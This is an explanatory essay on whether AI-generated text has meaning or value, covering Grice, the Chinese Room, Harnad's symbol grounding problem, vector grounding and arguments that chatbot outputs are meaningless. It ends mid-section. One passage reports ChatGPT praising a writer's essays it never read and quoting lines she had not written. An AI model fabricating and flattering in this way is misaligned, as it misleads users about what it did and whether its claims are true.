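# Symbols, meaning and value in AI systems: whether machine outputs mean anything, whether they matter, and what follows for design

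## What are we asking when we ask whether an AI output has meaning or value?

The debate about meaning and value in artificial intelligence centres on the text that language models produce. A language model is a neural network (a web of simple numerical units) trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to give answers people approve of. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People believe much of what these assistants produce and act on it, yet philosophers disagree about whether the words mean anything. According to Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, most users and engineers find it obvious that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning when it comes from Claude, while many linguists, cognitive scientists and philosophers argue that the leading theories of language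 imply that it does not.

People also disagree about whether AI-generated text has value beyond its usefulness, and whether anything is good or bad for the system that produced it. Some of the disagreement about meaning and value is real, but some arises because each word has several senses, and people arguing about one sense often get an answer about another.

### How a language model produces text

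Before a model predicts anything, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed set of tokens. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 for the model gpt-oss and 196,608 for Solar Open, the model it introduces. An English token is usually about a word long. Text in other languages is split into smaller pieces, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

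The software then replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. Training places the vectors of tokens with similar uses close together, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "soup". The network's layers adjust each vector based on the others, so "racket" can get one vector in a sentence about tennis and a different one in a sentence about noise.

The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written p(w | context), which is the probability of token w given everything so far. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks the most probable token or one slightly less probable, adds it to the context and runs the network again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The loop ends when the model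 produces a special token that marks the end of the response. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred passes through the network.

The probabilities come from training. In the main stage, pretraining, the network predicts each successive token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. A model that reliably completes "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic, and one that can finish a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies has learned that they are flowers. It may also learn to refer to a professor as "he".

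Pretraining alone produces a system that continues text, which often doesn't help someone who wants an answer. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Fine-tuning turns such a system into an assistant through further training that rewards answers meeting a standard such as accuracy or helpfulness. Developers train the model on good responses to instructions, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The standard in the paired comparisons is approval, and people approve of some falsehoods. In one published set of comparisons, the preferred answer to whether ketchup is a smoothie claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

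The system can run this loop without consulting a record of facts, although developers can attach a search engine or a database and feed its results into the context. Older text generators started from data. If a program turned weather data into a written forecast, for example, its designers could trace each phrase back to a figure. Stone and Stojnić point out that a chatbot generally has no such input to put into words, and that no designer decided what a given reply should convey. The forecast gets its meaning fairly transparently from its designers' intentions, but the chatbot's reply can't, so its meaning, if it has one, needs another explanation.

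### Kinds of meaning

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two senses of the verb "mean". In the first, it is a contradiction to say that a patient's spots meant measles but he didn't have measles. In the second, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake. Sentences also keep their meaning when they are false, so a chatbot's errors are not evidence that its sentences are meaningless.

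Grice also distinguished conventional meaning, which is what a sentence means in a language whatever its producer had in mind, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to convey by producing it on a particular occasion. On his analysis, a person means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. Suppose someone wants Mr X to believe that his wife is too familiar with Mr Y. A photograph of the pair would raise the suspicion even if Mr X came across it by accident, so Grice denies that someone who shows it to him means anything by it. A drawing of the same scene, by contrast, would persuade Mr X only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something, and not as a doodle.

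Slips of the tongue show that speaker meaning and conventional meaning can differ in ordinary speech. Stone and Stojnić imagine a speaker who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The speaker means something true about cats, but the sentence is a false claim about rats and would lose the speaker points in a trivia contest. It is harder to say whether sentences could have conventional meaning without any speaker meaning underlying it. Grice was inclined to think that speaker meaning was the more fundamental of the two.

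Representational content, unlike the previous two notions, concerns what goes on inside the machine. It is what an internal state of a brain or a model is about, so that the state can be right or wrong. For example, a network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop internal states that track where the pieces are, and such a state misrepresents the board if it puts a piece on the wrong square. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask when the states of a language model have content in this sense. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols in a machine could have a meaning that they do not merely inherit from human interpreters. They also warn that a system can have states with content and still have no mind, no understanding of language and no consciousness.

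When a widow says that a letter means a great deal to her, she is talking about how it matters to her, rather than what its sentences mean. In *The Aims of Interpretation*, Hirsch used "meaning" for the whole verbal meaning of a text and "significance" for that meaning in relation to something beyond it, such as another mind or another era. The personal part of this bears on AI outputs, so "significance" is used more narrowly here, for the way something matters to someone. The widow and a historian can agree about what every word of the letter means while it matters to them in different ways. Hirsch counted tone and mood as part of meaning, so the tenderness of a sentence belongs to its meaning, while whether it moves a particular reader is a matter of significance.

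### Kinds of value

A thing has instrumental value for what it brings about, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers often conflate this distinction with another, between the goodness a thing has in itself and the goodness it has through its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) includes Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which shows why the two distinctions should be kept separate. The pen may well be valuable for its own sake, but only because of what Lincoln did with it. If so, final value can depend on a thing's history, and the origin of an AI output may affect its value.

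Whether an object has value is a separate question from whether anything is good or bad *for* it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, health is good for John even if John is a villain and his being healthy doesn't make the world better. Nothing is good for a pen in that way. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) makes a similar point about mementos. People can value a memento as an end because it connects them to someone they love, but whether anyone could have reasons to act on the memento's behalf is a further question. A reader can therefore value an AI output for its own sake even if nothing is good or bad for the system that produced it.

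### One sentence, five questions

In an invented example, a woman has died and her son asks an AI assistant to draft a eulogy. He types in her name, her dates, her job in a school canteen and a few anecdotes, none of them about eating with other people. The draft contains the sentence "She never let anyone eat alone." He likes it and reads it out at the funeral, where his aunt weeps.

The case is realistic. Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (2026) is about Donna Guthrie, who asked ChatGPT to write her obituary soon after turning 80 and losing her brother.

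A person who asks whether the sentence in the eulogy "means anything" might be asking any of these:

1. Is it English with its usual meaning?
2. Does "she" refer to the dead woman?
3. Is there evidence that it is true?
4. Who answers for it?
5. Does it matter, and to whom?

The questions are about conventional meaning, reference (the relation between an expression and the thing it picks out), support, responsibility and significance. Some depend on others. For instance, unless "she" picks out somebody, there is no definite claim for evidence to support. But a yes to an earlier question does not imply a yes to a later one, and for each pair that people tend to confuse, there is a case where the two answers differ.

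*Usual meaning and an intention behind it.* A doctor types "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who then carries out a test on a patient. The doctor never meant to tell the nurse anything, but Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to insist that the nurse was only under an illusion of meaning. The eulogy sentence might likewise have its usual meaning with no intention behind it. This is open to dispute, because a wave that happens to leave the shape of a word in the sand has not written a word. Someone who thinks the assistant is more like the wave than the doctor will deny that the sentence has even its usual meaning.

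The usual meaning of a sentence may not determine whom or what it is about. "She is happy" has the same conventional meaning whether the speaker is pointing at a cat or talking about a friend. Suppose the son's notes had also mentioned his mother's sister, and the draft had placed the sentence straight after one about her. The sentence would still be correct English, but it would be about the wrong woman. How a pronoun gets its reference is controversial. The traditional answer is that the speaker's intention settles it, which is awkward if the assistant has none. Stone and Stojnić argue instead that rules of the language select the most prominent candidate in the discourse.

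*Reference and evidence.* In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, but it praised them in detail and quoted lines that she had not written. On the natural reading, phrases such as "those pieces" referred to her work, even though the claims about it were fabricated.

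*Truth and evidence.* The aunt may know that her sister sat down with every child who was eating alone. The sentence would then be true, but by luck, because nothing in the son's notes supported it. The assistant produced it because words like these are probable in a eulogy for a woman who worked in a canteen.

*Evidence and responsibility.* While the draft is still on his screen, the son has not told anyone anything. If he found a neighbour's letter confirming the sentence but then cut the sentence for length, he would have evidence for it without having asserted it. Once he reads the sentence aloud, he has vouched for it, with or without the letter, and the mourners can hold him to it. Whether the company that built the assistant shares that responsibility is a separate question.

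Whether someone takes responsibility for a text is separate from whether the text matters to its readers. A bank stands behind the figures in its form letters, but most customers throw the letters away. A family may keep an unsigned note from a dead woman's coat pocket longer than anything else of hers, though they have no one to ask about it.

A sentence can have the same usual meaning for two people but different significance. The caterer at a funeral understands "She never let anyone eat alone" as well as the aunt does, but it matters more to the aunt.

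An output can matter to a reader without mattering to the system that produced it. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and turning their words back into questions. Jurafsky and Martin recount that users became so involved that some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. The conversations plainly mattered to them, but hardly anyone would infer that they mattered to a set of text-substitution rules. Modern language models are vastly more complex than ELIZA, which may turn out to make a difference, but a reader's feelings are no better evidence of what matters to the system than they were then.

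Whether the system is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be the system, is a further question. The assistant could have no experience at all and still produce a sentence that is ordinary English, is about the right woman, is well supported, and is vouched for by her son and treasured by her family. Evidence that the assistant was conscious would not settle whether the son's mother ever sat down with anyone at lunch.

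## What is the grounding problem, and does it arise for today's models?

Something has to connect "she" in the eulogy to the dead woman for the word to refer to her. When her son says it, the connection could come from the times he saw her, ate with her and called her by name. A computer that only receives and sends text has done none of these things. The grounding problem is the question of what, other than the people who read its symbols, could connect them to things in the world. Philosophers and cognitive scientists first raised it about programs that followed hand-written rules, decades before language models.

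### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running the right program isn't enough for a computer to understand language. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it gives as a reply, and passes them back. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his replies from a Chinese speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. He is doing everything a computer running the program would do, so Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

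The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole of man, rulebook and slips might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. Defenders of the reply say that a system a man runs in his head may have properties he lacks. The two sides have long been deadlocked. But even someone who accepts the systems reply can ask what, in that room, connects the character for "horse" to horses.

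### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the interpretation of a symbol system could be intrinsic to the system, rather than come from people's heads, as the meaning of a book comes from its readers. He used the term "symbol system" strictly, for a system that has arbitrary tokens, such as marks on paper, and explicit rules for combining them purely by shape. An interpreter must also be able to systematically read the results as being about something. A thermostat doesn't qualify because, although it behaves as if it followed a rule about turning on the furnace below 70 degrees, it doesn't contain that rule in explicit form.

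He compared the task to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Invented words can put an English reader in the same position. Suppose a dictionary has these five entries:

- *fendle*: morp, tiv
- *morp*: dask
- *dask*: morp
- *tiv*: sleth
- *sleth*: tiv

Suppose a dictionary of an unfamiliar language defines "fendle" using "morp" and "tiv". It defines "morp" as "dask" and "dask" as "morp", and it defines "tiv" and "sleth" by each other in the same way. A careful reader can infer, for instance, that "morp" and "dask" are roughly interchangeable, but can't tell that "fendle" means zebra, "morp" horse, "dask" steed, "tiv" stripe and "sleth" band. The entries would fit yacht, boat, vessel, sail and canvas equally well. More entries would rule out some of these readings, but every word would still be defined only by other words.

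Harnad thought that someone who already speaks a language might, with great labour, learn Chinese from the dictionary, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. He thought it impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, which is closer to what a purely symbolic model of the mind has to do.

Searle wanted to refute a thesis about minds, while Harnad posed a problem that he hoped cognitive science could solve. The AI researcher Luc Steels (2008) points out in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* that Searle thought even a robot would lack intentionality, the directedness of mental states at things, because he took it to depend on biochemistry, much as lactation does. Harnad, by contrast, thought that solving his problem called for the right kind of robot. He added that a grounded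 robot might still lack subjective meaning, so a solution to his problem would not necessarily answer Searle.

### Harnad's solution

Harnad proposed to build language up from the senses. A horse projects a pattern onto the retina, and an *iconic representation* is an internal copy of that pattern. An animal or a robot can compare such copies to tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. The copies aren't enough to recognise a horse as a horse, because the shapes of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. That requires a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things they might be confused with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the right name.

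The name "horse" then refers to whatever this feature detector picks out, and "stripes" gets its own detector. The two names can be combined to define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra, but could identify horses and stripes, could then recognise one at first sight. In the invented dictionary, a reader who had been shown some morps and some tivs could work out what "fendle" means.

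Harnad thought that meaning requires both names tied to categories and a systematic way of combining those names into statements. He didn't think an iconic representation of a horse means a horse, any more than a camera's image does. His test is largely behavioural, in that the system must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

He later put the same idea in terms of direct and indirect grounding. A word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the thing it refers to, and indirectly grounded for someone who learns it through other words. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, reports research on dictionaries in which about 1,000 grounded words were enough to define all the rest. People blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from the sighted because their own experience grounds enough of the words in the explanation.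 He argues that a language model has no grounded words to start from, however many words it has processed. The dictionary research shows how small the starting vocabulary could be, but it doesn't show that this vocabulary has to come from the senses, which his critics dispute.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad also says explicitly that naming things on sight is not enough for direct grounding. The learner has to learn by trial, error and correction which features matter for acting correctly toward each kind of thing.

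### Robots that invent colour words

Designers can connect a machine's words to its surroundings by hand. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could carry out commands such as going to the next room and approaching the big pyramid in the corner. Steels grants that Shakey's words were connected to real objects, but its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and coded it in, so the meanings came from them.

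In 2005 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi turned this kind of complaint into a general requirement that a solution not rely on meanings the agent didn't develop itself. Designers may give an agent sensors, memory and the ability to learn, but they may not install symbols that already mean something or let someone who understands the symbols supply their meanings. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them broke this rule. For instance, a network that learns from labelled examples gets its categories from whoever labelled them.

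Steels agreed with the point about labelled examples, but claimed that his teams in Brussels and Paris had solved the problem with robots that play language games. In one game, two robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it. One of them, chosen at random, is the speaker, and it picks a sample without revealing which. Suppose it picks an orange one, and the others are red and blue. The speaker looks for a colour category that fits only the orange sample, and creates one if it has none. It then says its word for the category, inventing a word if necessary. The hearer finds the category it associates with the word and points to the sample that fits. The game succeeds if this is the sample the speaker picked. If it isn't, the speaker points to the right one and the hearer adjusts its category or its vocabulary.

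Nobody tells the robots where orange ends and red begins, or what to call either color. Steels's objective test of his claim is whether the robots become more successful over many games, and they do.

It is debatable whether the designers supplied any meaning in advance. They wrote the script of the game, decided that agreement about a sample counts as success, and gave the robots the gesture of pointing, which may already be too much on a strict reading of Taddeo and Floridi's demand. But people would also have trouble meeting the demand on that reading, since children learn most of their words from adults who already mean something by them. The games do establish that a group of machines can arrive at shared colour categories that nobody gave them. It is much less clear that the distinction between orange and red matters to a robot set to play this game. Steels thinks it should matter,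 and wrote in *Personal Dynamic Memories are Necessary to Deal with Meaning and Understanding* (2020) that symbols must be grounded in what is relevant to the agent, and that grounding based on success at prediction is something different. Pretraining rewards a language model only for prediction.

### From symbols to vectors

Harnad's problem doesn't obviously carry over to language models. His argument was about symbol systems, and in 1990 he denied that neural networks were symbol systems and made them part of his solution. The vectors in a language model also aren't arbitrary, as ordinary symbols are. The vector for "horse" reflects how people use the word, while the word's shape has nothing to do with its use.

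Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that using vectors instead of symbols doesn't remove the problem. A model trained on text relates vectors to other vectors, and nothing in that process obviously connects any of them to horses. They call this the vector grounding problem. Harnad agrees that vectors don't help, because he considers vector algebra another way of manipulating symbols by their shape. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier view, because the networks of 1990 did arithmetic too. The more important difference is the input. The network he proposed would receive the shapes that horses cast on a sensor, while a language model receives the word "horse".

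The best-known illustration is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the castaways discuss, but it becomes very good at detecting which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would give itself away once a castaway asked a question involving objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

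Language models now routinely give plausible answers to such questions, so the prediction was wrong about them. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, the castaways may never notice the switch, and the octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing except to the people who read them. This version rests entirely on intuition, which the story encourages by focusing on the octopus. The signals the octopus learned from were sent by people who had handled coconuts, and this shaped their patterns, so the patterns carry some information about coconuts. The dispute is over whether such an indirect link could be enough to give the octopus's messages meaning.

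### What form alone can teach

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) replaced the octopus with a mathematical model. The learner in this model never sees what any expression stands for, but it can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, and it always receives a true answer. The answers represent assertions in a text, such as a line of code that checks whether two quantities are equal.

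The learner has to turn each expression *e* into a representation R(*e*). A second program, D, then receives two representations and a context and has to say whether the expressions agree there, without asking anything further. If v(*e*, *c*) is the value of *e* in context *c*, the pair succeeds when, for all expressions *e* and *f* and every context *c*,

D(R(*e*), R(*f*), *c*) = "same" exactly when v(*e*, *c*) = v(*f*, *c*).

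The same procedure has to work for every language in a given class. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the meanings.

They proved that emulation is possible when every expression has the same value in every context, as in arithmetic without variables. The learner goes through all expressions in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the target, and uses the first match as the target's representation. If the order begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, then "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" both get the representation "4". The search always ends because the list includes the target itself.

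When values can change with context, there are classes of languages that no learner can emulate. Take the expression "n < M", where the context gives the value of n and M is a threshold built into the language. The learner isn't given M and has to compare the expression with "true". In one language there is no threshold and "n < M" always holds. The learner tries n = 5, n = 2,000 and n = 1,000,000, and gets the answer "same" each time. Eventually it has to stop asking and settle on a representation. But another language in the class has a threshold higher than any number it tried, and would have given the same answers. The learner therefore ends up with the same representations for both languages, and D must be wrong about one of them.

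The negative result doesn't rule out a learner that is right about nearly all the sentences people use. It seems relevant to English, which has many expressions whose value depends on context, such as "she", but it concerns perfect emulation of every language in an infinite class, by a learner with no expectations about which languages are likely. Perfect emulation also wouldn't solve Harnad's problem. A learner that emulated the invented dictionary would give "morp" and "dask" the same representation, but it still couldn't tell whether they were about horses or boats.

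### Five senses of "grounding"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding" itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière find five senses of it in the literature.

| Sense | What it connects | Example with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it represents | The word and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word's representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | The word and a mental image of a dog |
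| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what they are saying | Both take "the dog" to be the neighbour's terrier |
| Epistemic | A statement and stored knowledge | A claim about dogs and an entry in a database |

They argue by elimination that only referential grounding, which connects words to the things they stand for, solves Harnad's problem. Relational grounding connects words only to other words, as a dictionary does, so it leaves the problem in place. They allow an exception for logical words, because the meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it permits, such as the step from "A and B" to "A". A model that had mastered those inferences might have the word's whole meaning. The exception doesn't extend to words like "dog", which stand for things.

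Epistemic grounding doesn't explain how words refer, because the words in the source need a connection to the world as much as the words in the answer do. This was true of the medical rules consulted by MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, and it is true of the web pages an assistant searches. Developers often mean this kind of grounding when they call an answer "grounded", and it matters a great deal for whether there is evidence for the answer. Communicative grounding doesn't explain reference either, because two people can sort out which dog they are discussing only if each of them can already think about dogs.

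That leaves sensorimotor grounding, which connects the word "dog" to an image inside the system. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this links one representation to another and doesn't explain how the image comes to be about dogs.

This is the most contentious step, because it is supposed to eliminate Harnad's solution. Harnad had described the link between sensory representations and objects as "purely causal", running from the object through the sense organs to changes inside the system, so his proposal was never confined to relations among representations. In his 2023 reply, he agrees that the whole problem is about reference and says that the capacity to recognise and manipulate things secures reference. The objection works against a theory that stops at mental images, not against Harnad's.

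Harnad still has to explain what meaning requires beyond a causal link. The image in a camera also has a causal link to a horse, and he grants that it means nothing by itself. He needs to say why it is a *mistake* for the system to answer "horse" when it is shown a mule. The natural candidate in his account is the corrective feedback through which the system learned the category. That brings him close to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who require a suitable history of selection or learning as well as a causal link.

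A thought experiment in an earlier version of their paper separates the two kinds of grounding. Millions of people receive a brain implant at birth that records everything they perceive and do, and a neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would form rich connections between "dog" and the sight, sound and feel of dogs. But it would only have predicted recordings of people's lives, much as a language model predicts their text. This is a good reason to doubt that adding pictures to the training data solves the problem. It is a weaker objection to Harnad, who could reply that the network has never done anything with a dog.

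Eliminating the other four kinds of grounding also proves less than it may seem to. Coelho Mollo and Millière define referential grounding as whatever makes representations hook onto the world, so it was almost certain to survive, but the definition doesn't explain how representations do this. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that it is the only relevant kind and still argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Even if the other four can't produce reference by themselves, a system might need one of them to have it, as Harnad believes it needs the senses. Communication might also pass reference from people who have it to a newcomer, even though it can't create reference from nothing.

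Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, propose assessing several aspects of grounding separately instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Given the command "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl", they would check whether a machine identifies the right mug, whether success at such tasks shaped its internal states, whether it copes with typos and poor light, and whether it can handle "behind the bowl" in a new kitchen. They find that text-only models match intended meanings fairly well on linguistic tasks but have no history of success at tasks in the world. These separate results are more informative than a single verdict, but they don't settle how well a machine must do before its word "mug" refers to the mug.

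The grounding problem is most serious for a model trained only on text, but many current models also take in images, and some control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body doesn't help if the language model only sends commands to a separate controller. They are more interested in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement, so that some internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Harnad thought that a language model that was also an autonomous robot might mean what it said, if it could learn to recognise and handle things on a nearly human scale. He thinks no amount of text could ground an ordinary chatbot's words, while Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning may already have grounded some of them.

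## Why do some philosophers say that AI outputs are meaningless?

Even someone with no worries about grounding can doubt that a chatbot's sentences mean anything. The English word "bat" has a connection to flying mammals and another to sports equipment, and something has to determine which of them counts when the word turns up in a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that this takes an intention, and that language models don't have the right kind. Their argument is short:

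1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

The conclusion concerns the sentences themselves as well as whether a chatbot means anything by them. If it is right, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is neither true nor false when Claude produces it.

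Premise 1 belongs to a tradition that started with Grice, who hoped to explain the meanings of words and sentences in terms of what speakers intend to convey. David Kaplan later went further, claiming that a speaker's intention also determines which word a sound or a string of letters is. Stone and Stojnić, who reject this view, illustrate it with "He noticed a weird racket in the closet." English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for a loud noise began as an imitation of the sound. On Kaplan's view, only the writer's intention determines which of the two words is in the sentence.

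### Bats, glasses and a tall boy

In most of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, a speaker called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." If she has an animal in mind, she seems to have said that an animal is stuck there. But perhaps her intention matters only as a clue that helps her listeners interpret her. A more telling example therefore sets her intention against every clue they have. Sita thinks the thing in the window is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that she has said something false. If so, her intention outweighs the interpretation that everyone around her would reasonably give.

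Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers will take Maya to be wearing her own glasses. If they learn that Sita needs her red glasses to see anything far away, they will switch to Sita. Given other background information, they could take either woman to be wearing the other's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention could determine which reading is correct, and that if a model produced the two sentences, there would therefore be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses.

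Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall. If Sita says "Malik is quite tall", her sentence is true if she is comparing him with other boys his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. These philosophers grant that a model's sentence might get its comparison class from the user's prompt. This is a large concession, because chatbots nearly always answer someone. If a father asks whether his five-year-old is tall for his age, his question supplies the comparison class. Similarly, a question about flying mammals might settle the meaning of "bat" in the answer.

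Stone and Stojnić deny that a speaker's intentions determine what a pronoun refers to, even when the speaker is a person. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." When "her" has no special stress, people hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". They hear it even though Thatcher is the only woman in the sentence, and even after the speaker explains that he meant her. Stone and Stojnić conclude that, by a rule of English, the pronoun must refer to whoever has the same grammatical position in the first half of the sentence.

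The example is good evidence that an intention isn't enough to fix a pronoun's reference, but weaker evidence that intentions are unnecessary. In another of their examples, "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz is retaliating and Stanley if the sentence compares two things people did to Stanley. The rules give an answer once it is clear which of these the sentence describes, but something has to determine that, and the speaker's intention is an obvious candidate.

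### From some sentences to all

These cases show at most that a model's output may leave open which of several readings is correct, which doesn't make it meaningless. A sentence that could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment still can't be about just anything, and "Madrid is the capital of Spain" doesn't seem to be ambiguous in this way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye recognise the gap and offer a more general argument. Sounds and marks get their meaning only from conventions, which are arbitrary and vary from place to place, and people can communicate only if they share them. A speaker therefore has to settle on a particular set of conventions, which requires some beliefs about what the words mean, an intention to express something, and some idea of how others will understand it. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she is talking about footwear in Canadian English, but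 in British English she may be talking about the back of a car. Her intention determines which variety she is speaking.

They think her surroundings limit what she can mean by the sentence, whatever she intends. In Toronto, among Canadians, she can't use it to assert that there is something in the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect anyone to understand it that way.

Words can even mean something their speaker didn't intend, as when Stone and Stojnić's speaker says "rats" instead of "cats". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the speaker still intended to speak English and to say something about an animal, whereas a model intends nothing at all. The slip is evidence that words don't always mean exactly what their speaker intends, but it doesn't show that they could mean something with no intention behind them.

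More seriously, the general argument doesn't establish *whose* attitudes matter. "Bat" would presumably mean nothing if nobody had ever intended anything by it, but it doesn't follow that each use of the word needs its own intention. Coins have value only because of people's attitudes, but a coin that a faulty machine pays out by accident is worth as much as any other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words are different because something has to select the conventions that apply, but the producer's intention is not the only candidate. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to design intention, and other philosophers appeal to the way a community uses its words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer the appeal to community use partly with Saul Kripke's condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, traces the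 idea that the meaning is illusory to an approach that considers only producers' beliefs and intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even a model's "and" is meaningless, although the word's meaning may consist in the inferences it permits. A model can follow those inferences, but an electronic circuit that is on only when both of its inputs are on has the same structure, and it doesn't express "and". They conclude that a model's "and" means something only if the sentences it joins do. This argument extends their conclusion to logical words but doesn't add support for it, because it assumes that the joined sentences are meaningless.

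### Implicit attitudes

Premise 1 would be implausible if speakers had to think about conventions, since small children speak meaningfully without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only *implicit* attitudes, which show in behaviour but which a speaker may be unable to put into words. On their account, an implicit belief is a set of internal units that correspond to things in some domain and vary systematically with the properties of those things. Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist of her concepts for the words she understands, including separate concepts for the two meanings of "bat", the animal and the sports equipment. An implicit intention is a connection from an internal state to behaviour. If a thought that contains the animal concept leads Sita to say "bat", she intends to talk about the animal.

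This makes premise 1 easier to accept but premise 2 harder to defend. A model now needs only internal states that distinguish between meanings and affect which words it produces, rather than plans or self-awareness. Researchers can look for such states, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models can't have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with tokenisation. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges those that often occur together, so "ee" may become a token while "aa" does not. They argue that information about which units are meaningful is therefore lost before the network does anything. But software can convert the tokens back into the exact text. The tokens only lack labels that mark the meaningful units, and human listeners don't get such labels either. As Stone and Stojnić point out, "I want a racket"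 can sound just like "I want to rack it", and the listener has to work out where the words begin and end. The loss is also less severe in practice than Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest when they describe a model splitting "How" into three letters, because common English words usually have their own token.

They add that the same type of network can process images or proteins, so nothing in it indicates whether its vectors stand for words or for the brain activity of a fish. This is true of the network's design, but training on text tunes its internal numbers to text, and those numbers would be useless for processing a fish's brain activity. Nerve cells also carry similar electrical pulses whether the signal began in the eye or the ear.

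### Does "bat" get only one vector?

The most important reason these philosophers give is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the piece of equipment, so no state of the model could make it mean one rather than the other. The starting vector is the same in both cases, but the network's layers then revise it, so "bat" can end up with different vectors in sentences about animals and about baseball.

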